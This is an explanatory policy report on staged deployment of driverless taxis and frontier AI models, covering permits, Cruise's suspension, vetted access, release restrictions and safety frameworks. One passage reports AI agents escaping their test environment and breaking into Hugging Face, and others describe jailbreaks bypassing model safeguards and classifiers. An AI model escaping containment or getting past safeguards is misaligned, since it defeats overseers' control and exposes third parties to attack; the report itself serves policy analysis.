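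States can copy a council, an application form or a testing schedule without knowing the results of any trial, so those are likely to spread first. To copy a tool sensibly, they need to know how the work went before the trial, what changed during it and why any agency gave up on the tool.

Utah's prescription pilot is more useful to other states than most pilots, despite its limited results, because the state has published the agreement, the early figures and the medical board's objections. If Arizona goes ahead with Doctronic, its regulators can ask for outside evaluators and a pass mark from the start, and consult their medical board before signing.

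## Why have driverless vehicle services spread to some places and not others?

A driverless taxi service is a staged deployment in which public agencies, as well as the developer, decide on each step. Results in the United States have been very uneven. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, opened its first public service in Phoenix in 2020 and was running in 14 cities by September 2026. Its rival Cruise, owned by General Motors, held the same kinds of permit in California but lost two of them in October 2023 and never ran a driverless service again.

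State law explains much of why Nashville has a driverless service and New York doesn't. Waymo's safety record can't explain the difference, because it is the same record in every city. But Waymo and Cruise operated under the same law in San Francisco, and their outcomes differed because of one crash and what Cruise told the regulator about it.

### From safety driver to paying passenger

California splits the approval of driverless vehicle services between two agencies. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a vehicle is safe enough for public roads. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses passenger carriers, decides whether the company can carry the public and charge for it.

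| Stage | Agency | What it allows | What the company needs first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing with a safety driver | DMV | Driving on any public road in the state, with a person ready to take over | A testing permit and proof that it can pay for damage |
| Testing without one | DMV | An empty driver's seat, in approved places and conditions | 50,000 test miles with a safety driver |
| Deployment | DMV | Driving outside a test programme | 50,000 test miles without a safety driver, a safety case and crash data |
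| Passenger pilot | CPUC | Free rides for the public | The matching DMV testing permit |
| Passenger deployment | CPUC | Fares and shared rides | Permits from both agencies |

The mileage requirements come from rules that the California DMV adopted in April 2026 and summarised in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Waymo and Cruise got their first permits under older rules. The passenger stages come from pilot programmes that banned fares and from a decision creating the paid services, which CPUC (2020) announced. According to the law firm Covington (2026), the DMV's new rules leave the passenger stages unchanged.

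A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. California DMV's *Order to Adopt* requires a company's safety case to cover the hardware, AI, cybersecurity and company operations, and lets the department consult outside experts. The company must also submit a year of data on collisions, hard braking and vehicles that got stuck.

Most of the evidence that the car is safe has to come from the safety case, because 50,000 miles is far too short a distance to measure how often a car crashes. A car that crashed as often as an average human driver would have about an 80% chance of driving that far without a police-reported crash. The miles are more useful for exposing the car to local streets.

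Few companies have reached the later stages of California's permit process. In autumn 2026, 26 companies could test with a safety driver, six could test without one and four had deployment permits, according to California DMV (2026). One of the four was Mercedes-Benz, whose permit covered daytime driving on certain highways at up to 40 mph. Tesla's robotaxi company could test only with a safety driver. Some of the 26 may never have wanted to run a taxi service, so the numbers don't show how many tried and failed.

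### Cruise loses its permits

On 10 August 2023, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) let Cruise and Waymo charge for driverless rides in San Francisco (CPUC, *Autonomous Vehicle Passenger Service Programs*). The decision belonged to the state. The city had wanted the commission to impose safety requirements first and expand the services in steps, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney applauds DMV decision and reiterates call on CPUC* (2023).

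Less than eight weeks later, on the evening of 2 October, a car hit a pedestrian, who fell into the path of a Cruise vehicle. The Cruise vehicle braked hard but ran over the pedestrian before stopping. It then started to pull over with the pedestrian still underneath, moving about 20 feet at up to 7 mph.

Cruise met the DMV and the highway patrol the next day. California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023) states that the video Cruise showed them ended when the car first stopped, and that Cruise didn't mention the second movement. The DMV learned of that movement from another government agency, asked for the full video and received it on 13 October. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and for driverless testing, mainly on the grounds that the cars weren't safe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information.

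The case exposes a weakness in incident reporting. The DMV depended on Cruise for its evidence and learned that some was missing only because a second agency knew more. California's rules require a car's data recorder to cover only the 30 seconds before a collision, but Cruise's most damaging omission concerned what happened afterwards. A rule requiring companies to hand over the complete recording, up to the point when emergency crews take charge of the car, would have covered what Cruise left out.

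California now collects more data, including miles driven, system failures and stuck vehicles. Companies still supply these figures, but regular figures are harder to edit than a video shown at one meeting because the department can compare them with police and federal records. The federal records also have gaps. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), found that companies had blacked out parts of nearly all the crash descriptions they sent to the federal road safety agency, and some descriptions entirely.

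The stages also let regulators move Cruise back to an earlier stage without banning it altogether. Cruise kept its permit to test with a safety driver, according to the California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023), and could apply to get the other two back once it had fixed the problems. The suspension had no set end date.

Cruise's suspension was reversible in law but not in practice. A suspended robotaxi company earns no fares but still has to pay for its engineers and cars, and it may lose the public's trust. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand.

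Since April 2026 the DMV has had the milder option of limiting a company's fleet size, locations or speed, or the weather in which its cars may drive. If the cars handle fog badly, the department can keep them off the road in fog and let the service run at other times. The new power would probably not have saved Cruise, because a regulator can only choose a sensible limit if it trusts what the company tells it about the fault.

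Waymo has also had worrying incidents. Federal investigators opened an inquiry after one of its cars hit a nine-year-old in a school zone, causing minor injuries. Waymo continued to expand, so a crash with a pedestrian doesn't automatically end a service.

### Fourteen cities and 271 million miles

In late 2025, Waymo offered driverless rides in five cities: Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It reached 14 cities when it began gradually admitting users in Denver, San Diego and Tampa (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, Fox Business).

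Waymo is secretive about its fleet. Bloomberg's estimates, which Herger (2026), in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat*, reproduces, add up to at least 3,600 cars:

| Area | Cars |
|---|---|
| San Francisco | over 1,200 |
| Los Angeles | over 900 |
| Phoenix | over 500 |
| Austin | over 300 |
| Atlanta and Miami | over 200 each |
| Nashville and Dallas | about 100 each |
| Orlando and Houston | over 50 each |
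| San Antonio and Denver | dozens each |

Waymo says its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, counting only the five older areas. In four of those areas, its cars drove about 92 million miles in the first half of 2026.

Waymo also expands within cities. In one week in October 2026, it added nearly 250 square miles across five existing service areas (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). In September, it completed 1.53 million rides in California, its busiest month there.

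### How Waymo's crash rate compares with human drivers'

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano and colleagues, 2025) is the latest peer-reviewed comparison and covers 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025. It uses the crash reports that companies must send to the federal government for Waymo, and police crash records and state mileage figures for the human benchmark. The benchmark covers the same kinds of vehicle and road in the same places.

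Waymo had significantly fewer crashes than human drivers that caused any injury, caused a serious injury or set off an airbag. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, with 96% fewer injury crashes (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%). Injury crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists also fell significantly. None of the 11 crash types was significantly more common for Waymo.

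The researchers work for Waymo, so the independent IIHS study is a valuable check. Driverless car companies have to report tiny scrapes that human drivers usually ignore, so Teoh and colleagues read the descriptions of 736 crashes, involving several companies, and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 crashes that met this test over about 50 million miles.

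A third approach uses insurance claims, which don't depend on anyone calling the police. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of claims from 25.3 million Waymo miles.

| Source | Miles | Difference from human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Teoh and colleagues | 50 million | 68% fewer crashes that a reasonable person would report, 81% fewer injury crashes |
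| Insurance claims | 25.3 million | 88% fewer claims for property damage, 92% fewer for injuries |
| Waymo | 271.3 million | 82% fewer injury crashes, 95% fewer with serious injury or death |

The insurance result hardly changed when the researchers compared Waymo only with recent cars that have modern driver assistance, so Waymo's advantage doesn't come merely from using newer cars than most people drive.

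The size of the effect depends heavily on the benchmark used for human drivers. In San Francisco, Waymo assumes that human drivers would have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues use 1.27. Waymo adds an estimate of unreported crashes and gives more weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most, while Teoh and colleagues use unadjusted police reports for the whole urban area. Both methods are defensible and favour Waymo, but a single percentage suggests more precision than the data allow.

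There are other reasons for caution:

- About half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS study's crashes were empty, so fewer people could get hurt.
- None of these miles were on freeways, so the results don't cover high-speed driving there.
- Nobody died in a Waymo crash in the IIHS study, but human drivers in those areas had only about one fatal crash per 45 million miles. Zero deaths in 50 million miles is too little evidence to compare death rates.
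- The human average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. Beating it doesn't show that the cars drive as well as a careful person.

Waymo's safety advantage has also held up as the service grew, unlike the effects of many policies that governments tried in small trials. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that an earlier study covering 7.1 million miles found 80% fewer injury crashes, and Waymo's figure is now 82%. The benchmarks have changed, so the two numbers aren't strictly comparable, but there is no sign of a large drop.

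### Does a good record in Phoenix count in Los Angeles?

California gives robotaxi companies little credit for testing done elsewhere. A company must drive the required 50,000 test miles on public roads throughout its *operational design domain*, the places and conditions in which it wants the car to drive. A company that already has a permit must usually test for another 25,000 miles before making a major change to that domain. Companies can describe their Arizona record in the safety case, but the Arizona miles don't count towards the minimum.

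California treats heavy trucks differently. They must complete 500,000 miles at each testing stage, but up to 400,000 of those can be driven in other states if the company files the same reports that California requires for in-state testing. California may allow this because interstate highways vary less than city streets. This partial recognition is workable because the state can see the data from outside testing and still requires at least 100,000 local miles at each stage.

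The IIHS results support some local testing. Waymo's crash rate was 76% below the human rate in Phoenix and 71% below it in Los Angeles, but only 35% below it in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, although that figure is based on two crashes in just over half a million miles. Waymo's own data now cover 21 million miles in Austin and show 84% fewer injury crashes. Teoh and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to cities Waymo enters later or to other companies.

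Insurers face the same problem when they set premiums in a new city. They can rely at first on the company's record elsewhere, then give more weight to local claims as they accumulate. This approach seems sensible for regulators too, because it uses the evidence from the first 271 million miles without treating it as conclusive.

Waymo relies heavily on its earlier safety record when it expands. It added nine cities in about ten months, which was hardly enough time to drive the miles needed to measure a crash rate in each one first. But it still tests locally and starts small. In July 2026 it was testing in Philadelphia without offering driverless rides, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The public can't yet check whether Waymo's safety record holds in the nine newer cities, because the company publishes crash comparisons only where it has driven enough miles.

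### China and Britain

China has tested driverless vehicles city by city. Baidu, a technology company, began charging for fully driverless rides in parts of Wuhan and Chongqing in August 2022, with permission from the local authorities. In November 2023, four national ministries set up a pilot for highly automated vehicles. A carmaker applies jointly with the firm that will operate its vehicles, with the support of the city where the vehicles will drive. The ministries chose nine of these groups in June 2024.

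A supportive city can solve practical problems quickly, for example by choosing suitable routes and improving roads. But as with China's earlier policy experiments, good results in such places may not hold elsewhere.

Britain passed a national law before it started its pilots. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 created permits for driverless passenger services, and the government later brought the first small pilots forward to spring 2026, ahead of the full rules planned for 2027. A taxi-like service also needs the consent of the local licensing authority, which in London is Transport for London.

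Under the Act, automated vehicles should also be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". This is a higher standard than being safer than the average driver, which is what most American crash studies measure. Waymo's figures are encouraging for a British regulator but don't directly show whether its vehicles meet the Act's standard.

### Law, politics and money

Nobody seems to have measured how much each cause contributes to the spread of driverless taxis, but comparing places helps to separate the causes. Seven of Waymo's 14 cities are in Texas and Florida, where state law prevents cities from making their own rules for driverless vehicles, which fits the idea that permissive law attracts services. But more than half of Waymo's cars are in California, which has some of the strictest rules in the country. A company will evidently accept strict rules if they offer a route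 to paid service and the market is large enough.

New York has no such route, because state law requires a person at the wheel. Waymo was testing in New York City in late 2025, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*. In February 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul withdrew a proposal to allow commercial robotaxis outside New York City because it lacked support in the legislature. More safe miles in Phoenix might persuade some legislators, but driverless service would still require a change in the law.

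Local politics matters most where local officials have a formal say. San Francisco's objections didn't stop the CPUC from approving paid rides, but a similar objection from London's transport authority could block a permit. Requiring approval from two state agencies can also slow expansion. After the DMV approved a wider area for Waymo, the company still needed the CPUC's permission to carry passengers in San Diego.

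Even with permission, a company has to map the streets and find depots where it can charge, clean and repair its cars. Extending a service into the next suburb is therefore usually easier than opening in a new city, which probably helps explain October's growth in existing areas. In Austin and Atlanta, Waymo offers its rides through Uber, so it doesn't have to build its own customer base there.

Cost may limit the spread of driverless taxis to smaller towns. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars in California drive nearly half of their miles without a passenger. Cars have to drive to their next customer or back to a depot, and these trips are likely to be longer where people live further apart. A town that welcomes driverless taxis, has suitable laws and accepts the safety evidence could still have too few passengers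 to pay for them.

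## Has staged release become normal practice among AI developers?

Staged release has only partly become normal practice. In 2026 several leading developers first gave a model that was unusually good at hacking to a small group of vetted users. Anthropic and OpenAI did this in the United States, and Z.ai did it in China. But developers largely set their own conditions for moving to the next stage, and one company's restraint delays wide access to such capabilities only until somebody else releases a similar model. In November Anthropic also paused the general release of new *frontier models*, meaning general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. By 5 December no rival seemed to have followed.

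### Four sizes in nine months

GPT-2 was a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, which was impressive in 2019. OpenAI announced it that February but published only the smallest of four versions. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the release, explains that the company feared people would use the larger versions to write fake news, impersonate others in emails or fill social media with abusive posts.

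| Parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) | Release in 2019 |
|---|---|
| 124 million | February |
| 355 million | May |
| 774 million | August |
| 1.5 billion | November |

GPT-2 was a real staged deployment, with a decision before each step. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) describes the aim as buying time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt. Between steps, OpenAI shared models with research partners and looked for signs of misuse, but found very few. It also learned about helpful uses and discussed with other researchers when it is responsible to publish a model. In August 2019, OpenAI still thought that a partner's findings or misuse of the 774-million-parameter version might change its plan for the largest one.

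That same month Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two computer scientists from Brown University, published a reproduction of the full-size model, so anyone who wanted a model of that size could get one even if OpenAI withheld its original. Other developers released larger models that autumn. OpenAI kept to its schedule anyway, to give future developers a "test case" of a complete staged release.

The GPT-2 release showed that a company could release a model in stages and work with outsiders between them, but not that the stages prevented any harm. Misuse may have been rare because of the delay or because GPT-2 wasn't very useful to criminals, or it may only have seemed rare because machine-written text is hard to spot. Nobody had a comparison that could separate these explanations.

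### From waiting lists to vetted users

Developers more often staged a release by letting in more users over time than by releasing ever larger versions of one model. In 2020 OpenAI offered GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, through a paid interface, so customers could send it text but didn't get a copy of the model. Until November 2021 they also had to join a waiting list.

A developer that keeps the model on its own computers can watch for misuse, improve its safeguards, ban users and withdraw the model. It loses these options for good once it publishes the *weights*, another name for the parameters, because anyone can then run and alter a copy. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) sets out this difference in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

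In 2022, Stability AI planned to offer its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on a hosted service before publishing the weights, but the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted release, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). The paper also notes that staged releases have no standard length. Serious research on a model's effects on society usually takes weeks or months, and sometimes years.

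### Who could use Claude Mythos Preview?

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. It had found one in the operating system OpenBSD that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Anthropic gave access to defenders through a programme described in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), and widened it in steps:

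| Date in 2026 | Who had access |
|---|---|
| 7 April | Eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software |
| Early June | About 150 more organisations |
| 9 June | The public, through a version with safeguards called Fable 5; vetted users, through a less restricted version called Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | No customers, after an order from the US government |
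| 1 July | The public again |
| 6 October | Security teams that qualify for one of three access tiers, as well as the public |

Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* reports that Glasswing had roughly 200 partners in more than 15 countries after the June expansion.

In April, Anthropic made wider release conditional on safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs. Nine weeks later, it judged the safeguards good enough. They rely on classifiers, separate AI systems that detect risky requests. If someone asks Fable 5 for help with an attack, the classifier passes the request to an older, weaker model. This happens in fewer than 5% of sessions, and some of the redirected requests are harmless.

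Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, so the public got most of its abilities, while the classifiers restricted access to the ones that had caused concern.

Anthropic had some good evidence for its decision. Outside testers spent over 1,000 hours looking for a *universal jailbreak*, a trick that gets past the safeguards for a wide range of requests, and found none. But AISI made progress towards one in a short initial test. Anthropic expected that someone would eventually succeed, and aimed to make jailbreaks take enough time and resources that it could catch them in time.

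Neither the April nor the June announcement set a pass mark for the condition, a weakness shared by Utah's first prescription trial. Outsiders therefore couldn't tell whether Anthropic had met the condition or had decided that it was time to launch. The company also had commercial reasons to conclude that the condition was met.

The US government evidently had a different standard. Three days after the launch, it ordered Anthropic to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including its own employees, which in practice meant switching both models off for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the order gave no details but seemed to concern a jailbreak. According to Anthropic, the jailbreak had exposed only a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. It argued that withdrawing models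 over such a jailbreak would stop nearly all new releases across the industry.

Access returned after less than three weeks. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) calls this a "fragile truce". Anthropic judged that the condition had been met, and the government eventually accepted the release, but the two had never agreed beforehand on what would satisfy the condition.

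Developers sometimes stage rollouts for reasons other than safety. Anthropic planned to include Fable 5 in subscriptions for two weeks, remove it and restore it later, but only because the company was short of computing capacity.

### Did other developers copy vetted access?

OpenAI adopted a similar arrangement, at least partly under pressure. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the US government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first. When OpenAI released the model more widely in July, it kept the strongest cyber defence functions inside a programme called Daybreak Trusted Access for Cyber, according to SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming*.

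Z.ai had no such order from Washington. Its handling of its new model, GLM-5.3, looks much like Glasswing. In August it gave selected security partners controlled access to the model, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that Z.ai also published a list of 2,436 vulnerabilities across 269 open-source projects.

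The resemblance ended at the next stage. By mid-September GLM-5.3 was an *open-weight* model, which anyone can download. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor, but their basic complaint doesn't depend on those percentages, because anyone with a copy of the model can remove its safeguards.

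Anthropic has gone furthest towards making vetted access permanent. In October it moved Glasswing's members into a standing Cyber Verification Program with three tiers, and it now has a similar programme for life scientists. Its newest restricted model, Mythos 5.2, is available through both. Vetted access is now routine at Anthropic and has spread to other companies in a looser form.

### How much time does one developer's restraint buy?

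A restriction helps defenders only while attackers lack an equally capable model. Attackers can get one when the developer releases its own model in a form that is easy to misuse, when a rival does so, or when an open-weight model catches up. The time bought is the shortest of these three:

time bought = min(restriction, rival's release, open-weight lag)

OpenAI withheld the largest version of GPT-2 for nine months, but others reproduced it after six, so withholding it delayed public access to such a model by at most six months.

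For cybersecurity, Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, gives the October 2026 estimate of the research group Epoch AI. GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model, scored where the best closed models had stood six to seven months earlier. Suppose that no rival releases a dangerous model sooner:

| Restriction | Time bought if the public version is easy to misuse | Time bought if its safeguards hold |
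|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 months | 6–7 months |
| 12 months | 6–7 months | 6–7 months |

A three-month restriction gives defenders a three-month head start if the model's safeguards are weak. If the safeguards work, attackers have to wait for an equivalent open-weight model, which gives defenders another three or four months. A twelve-month restriction doesn't give defenders a longer head start, because during its last five or six months attackers can download an equivalent model while many defenders still can't use the restricted one.

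Good safeguards can therefore be worth as much as a long restriction, and they let ordinary customers use the model in the meantime. This supports Anthropic's decision to release Fable 5 after two months, if its classifiers work.

The lag is uncertain and depends on the task. AISI put it at four to seven months in July, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. By Z.ai's figures, GLM-5.3 slightly beat Mythos 5 at finding flaws (84.5% against 83.8%) but did much worse at turning them into working attacks (54.4% against 78.0%). In November tests by the firm Vals, an open DeepSeek model completed 73% of hacking tasks and OpenAI's restricted model completed 81% (The Geek, *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей*).

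Rivals could shorten the time further. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed one of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen, in April, the same month as Mythos Preview. The time gained from Anthropic's restriction therefore depended partly on how well OpenAI protected its own model.

Restrictions can't keep a capability away from criminals for long, as Uren (2026) argues in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, but four to seven months is enough to repair a lot of software if people start at once. AISI describes this lag as preparation time, while Uren and others conclude from the same trend that restrictions are pointless. Uren's article appeared in June, just after cybersecurity agencies in five allied countries had warned organisations to prepare for faster attacks.

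### What defenders have to finish in that time

Glasswing's members found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities, but finding a flaw protects people only after someone has written a fix and users have installed it.

A company that makes software for hospital pharmacies might use early access to a restricted model to find a serious flaw in its software in the first month. If it then took two months to write and test a fix, and hospitals installed the fix at an even pace over the next three months, the whole process would take six months.

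- If attackers get a similar model after three months, the repair has only just become available and no hospital has installed it.
- If they get one after four months, the low end of AISI's range, a third of the hospitals are safe.
- If they get one after six to seven months, all the hospitals are safe. Extending the restriction to twelve months would do nothing more for this flaw.

A three-month head start would be enough if the hospitals installed the repair automatically within days. Speeding up installation may therefore help more than another month of restricted access.

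Publishing a fix can even create a new danger, because attackers can study it to find the flaw. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested this in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, using the Firefox browser, whose developer had published some fixes before sending them to users. GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the cost at roughly $1,000 per release. Software makers that publish their code as they write it will need to get fixes to users much faster, whether or not the next powerful model starts out restricted.

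### Anthropic pauses general release

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced three measures in an essay. The company has paused general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. It has also delayed the start of pretraining, the first and largest phase of training, for its next model from November to January. Finally, for 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use that model for research meant to make future models more capable.

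Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) adds that safety and security researchers can use the new model during the 14 days if Anthropic considers it safe to use internally. The article also reports that the company has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, is moving more than 100 others, and will postpone pretraining again if it isn't satisfied by January.

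Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* argues that nobody outside Anthropic can check any of this. The company chose the original date for pretraining, will choose the new one and decides when its safeguards are adequate. It also kept releasing products on time, including Fable 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. The critic accepts that some delay happened, because Anthropic had already disclosed one in its October prospectus and a false statement there would carry legal risk.

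So far there is no sign of a matching pause elsewhere. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Those releases came before Amodei's essay, so they don't show that Google rejected the essay's approach. Five days is also very little time for a large company to change its plans.

An earlier proposal from Amodei drew more support. In September he called for a slower pace of development and promised to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind expressed support, and that OpenAI promised to admit evaluators too. Rivals were quicker to match this measure, which left their release dates alone. But the blogger thezvi reports in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier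 Essay* that evaluators haven't received the full employee-like access they were promised, partly because companies want to protect trade secrets.

### What does restraint cost the company?

Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that safety measures could cost it revenue and slow its progress relative to competitors. In October Amodei wrote that the company had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up much of a lead of several months. Even a six-week delay matters, because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, according to Amodei, as quoted in WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

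Financial benefits can offset some of what developers lose through staged release. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the November announcement, although index funds had to buy them that day regardless of the news. Restricted models can also earn money. Once Glasswing's free credits ran out, partners were to pay two and a half times what Anthropic later charged for Fable 5.

Amodei argues that responsible behaviour also spreads through hiring. When recruits choose Anthropic for a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become more interested in it. This is a plausible way for competition to spread a practice, though it should work best for practices that require little sacrifice. And as thezvi points out, recruits may name whatever they think Anthropic wants to hear.

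If restraint is expensive and rivals don't join in, a company has good reason to want a law that binds everyone. Amodei wants Congress to make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help improve the next generation. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, objects that such rules would let established companies shut out newcomers and would give officials too much power. Amodei's proposals would exempt most start-ups because they cover only developers at or near the frontier, but they don't address the concern about officials' power.

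### Who gets the protection?

Vetted access gives the best defensive tools to organisations the developer already knows of. The first Glasswing partners included some of the world's richest companies, which already employed many security experts. A small hospital or a volunteer who maintains a widely used program may need these tools more.

The danger was evident in the summer of 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In Cybernews' *Open-weight AI models test cybersecurity defenses*, technology executive Philip Rathle says Hugging Face defended itself with open models because it couldn't get access to frontier models that were capable enough.

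Anthropic has answered part of this objection by adding partners, donating $4 million to open-source security groups and letting security teams apply. Members also protect other people when they fix widely used software. But governments can still narrow the list. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that a group of US organisations regained access to Mythos 5 first after the June order.

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* proposed in 2021 that a neutral "staged release board" should choose who gets early access. Such a board could choose users the developer might overlook. Testers would also be freer to report embarrassing faults, because the developer couldn't drop them from the list. Anthropic has suggested that an independent body might eventually be best suited to run work like Glasswing, but for now Anthropic decides who gets access.

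### Is a model safer if it stays inside the company?

Keeping a model internal prevents outsiders from misusing it, unless they steal it. But it doesn't protect anyone from what the model does while staff test or use it, and the attack on Hugging Face came from a test. Keeping the model internal also means far fewer people can look for its faults.

Internal use can also speed up the development of the next model. METR, a non-profit that Anthropic invited to review its data and interview its staff, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Its researchers attributed much of this speedup to help from AI. A company that stops releasing models but keeps using them for research could therefore move further ahead of what the public and regulators have seen.

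The 14-day wait is meant to give people time to study a new model before it helps build its successor. It is short compared with the time between Anthropic's own releases. The company launched Fable 5 on 9 June and Fable 5.2 on 9 November, with Fable 5.1 in between, or about one model every 11 weeks. Two weeks is less than a fifth of that interval, while 60 to 90 days would take up most or all of it. Either wait would slow research by less than these proportions, because staff can keep working with the previous model.

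The exemption for safety research is sensible, since researchers can't make a model safer without using it. But the same work can also make the model more capable, as a better method for catching its mistakes does. Anthropic decides whether a project counts as safety research, so an outsider would need to see the company's internal research to know whether it had observed the wait.

Amodei's proposed law would deal with internal use more directly. Developers would have to assess the risks of a new frontier model when they start training it, when they begin to use it internally, and before they release it. Authorities could halt internal training or use if the danger to society was unacceptable.

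## Have outside safety tests and company safety frameworks become standard practice?

Safety frameworks, in which an AI developer sets out how it will handle dangerous abilities in its models, are now standard among the leading American developers, and California law requires them. Outside tests before release have also become common, but they remain largely voluntary, and the testers have no power to delay a release. Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models in 2025 and don't seem to have done so again.

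### How a company policy became law

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The company named dangerous abilities, such as giving a novice real help with a biological weapon, and promised to test new models for them. If a model crossed the threshold for one of these abilities, Anthropic had to add stronger safeguards before release or, for the worst dangers, before further training, and had to stop if it couldn't add them.

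| Date | Document | Who it covers |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Responsible Scaling Policy | Anthropic |
| December 2023 | Preparedness Framework | OpenAI |
| May 2024 | Seoul commitments | 16 companies at first, including Google, Meta and the Chinese developer now called Z.ai |
| July 2025 | EU Code of Practice | Developers that sign it to show they comply with the AI Act |
| September 2025 | California's SB 53 | Large developers of frontier models |
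| December 2025 | New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models |

MarketNews' *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), a Russian summary of an Anthropic announcement, reports that Anthropic credits its policy with prompting OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write similar ones and with influencing the laws. The timing is consistent with this claim, but the British government had also asked leading developers to publish safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023, so both companies had another reason to write them.

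At a summit in Seoul, the 16 companies promised to publish frameworks by February 2025 and to say which risks they would consider intolerable. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risks below the intolerable level. METR counted twelve published frameworks in 2025, so some signatories had not published one.

The EU's code also calls for a framework. Signing is optional, and Meta refused, but the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks whether or not they sign. SB 53 requires certain developers to publish their frameworks, report serious safety incidents and protect whistleblowers, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. New York's law has similar requirements.

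Laws now permanently require company safety frameworks, a practice that one company started two years before the first state law. But the American laws don't require a framework to include a promise to stop if the risk is too high. California lets each developer set its own thresholds and requires it to follow the framework it writes. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broader California bill that would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe.

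### What did two current frameworks keep?

Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks have kept their basic structure, but both companies have made the promises in them more flexible. The entries on OpenAI's safeguards, outside review and competitors come from the 2025 version of its framework.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Safety levels, which the current version covers in an appendix | "High" and "Critical" levels for each type of danger |
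| Safeguards | Company commitments, separate from recommendations for the whole industry | Required before release at High, and also during development at Critical |
| Outside review | A procedure for choosing reviewers and giving them access | Outside tests where the company considers them useful |
| Competitors | An appendix on how rivals' conduct affects its commitments | Can relax safeguards if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without them |
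| Who can revise it | Anthropic | OpenAI |

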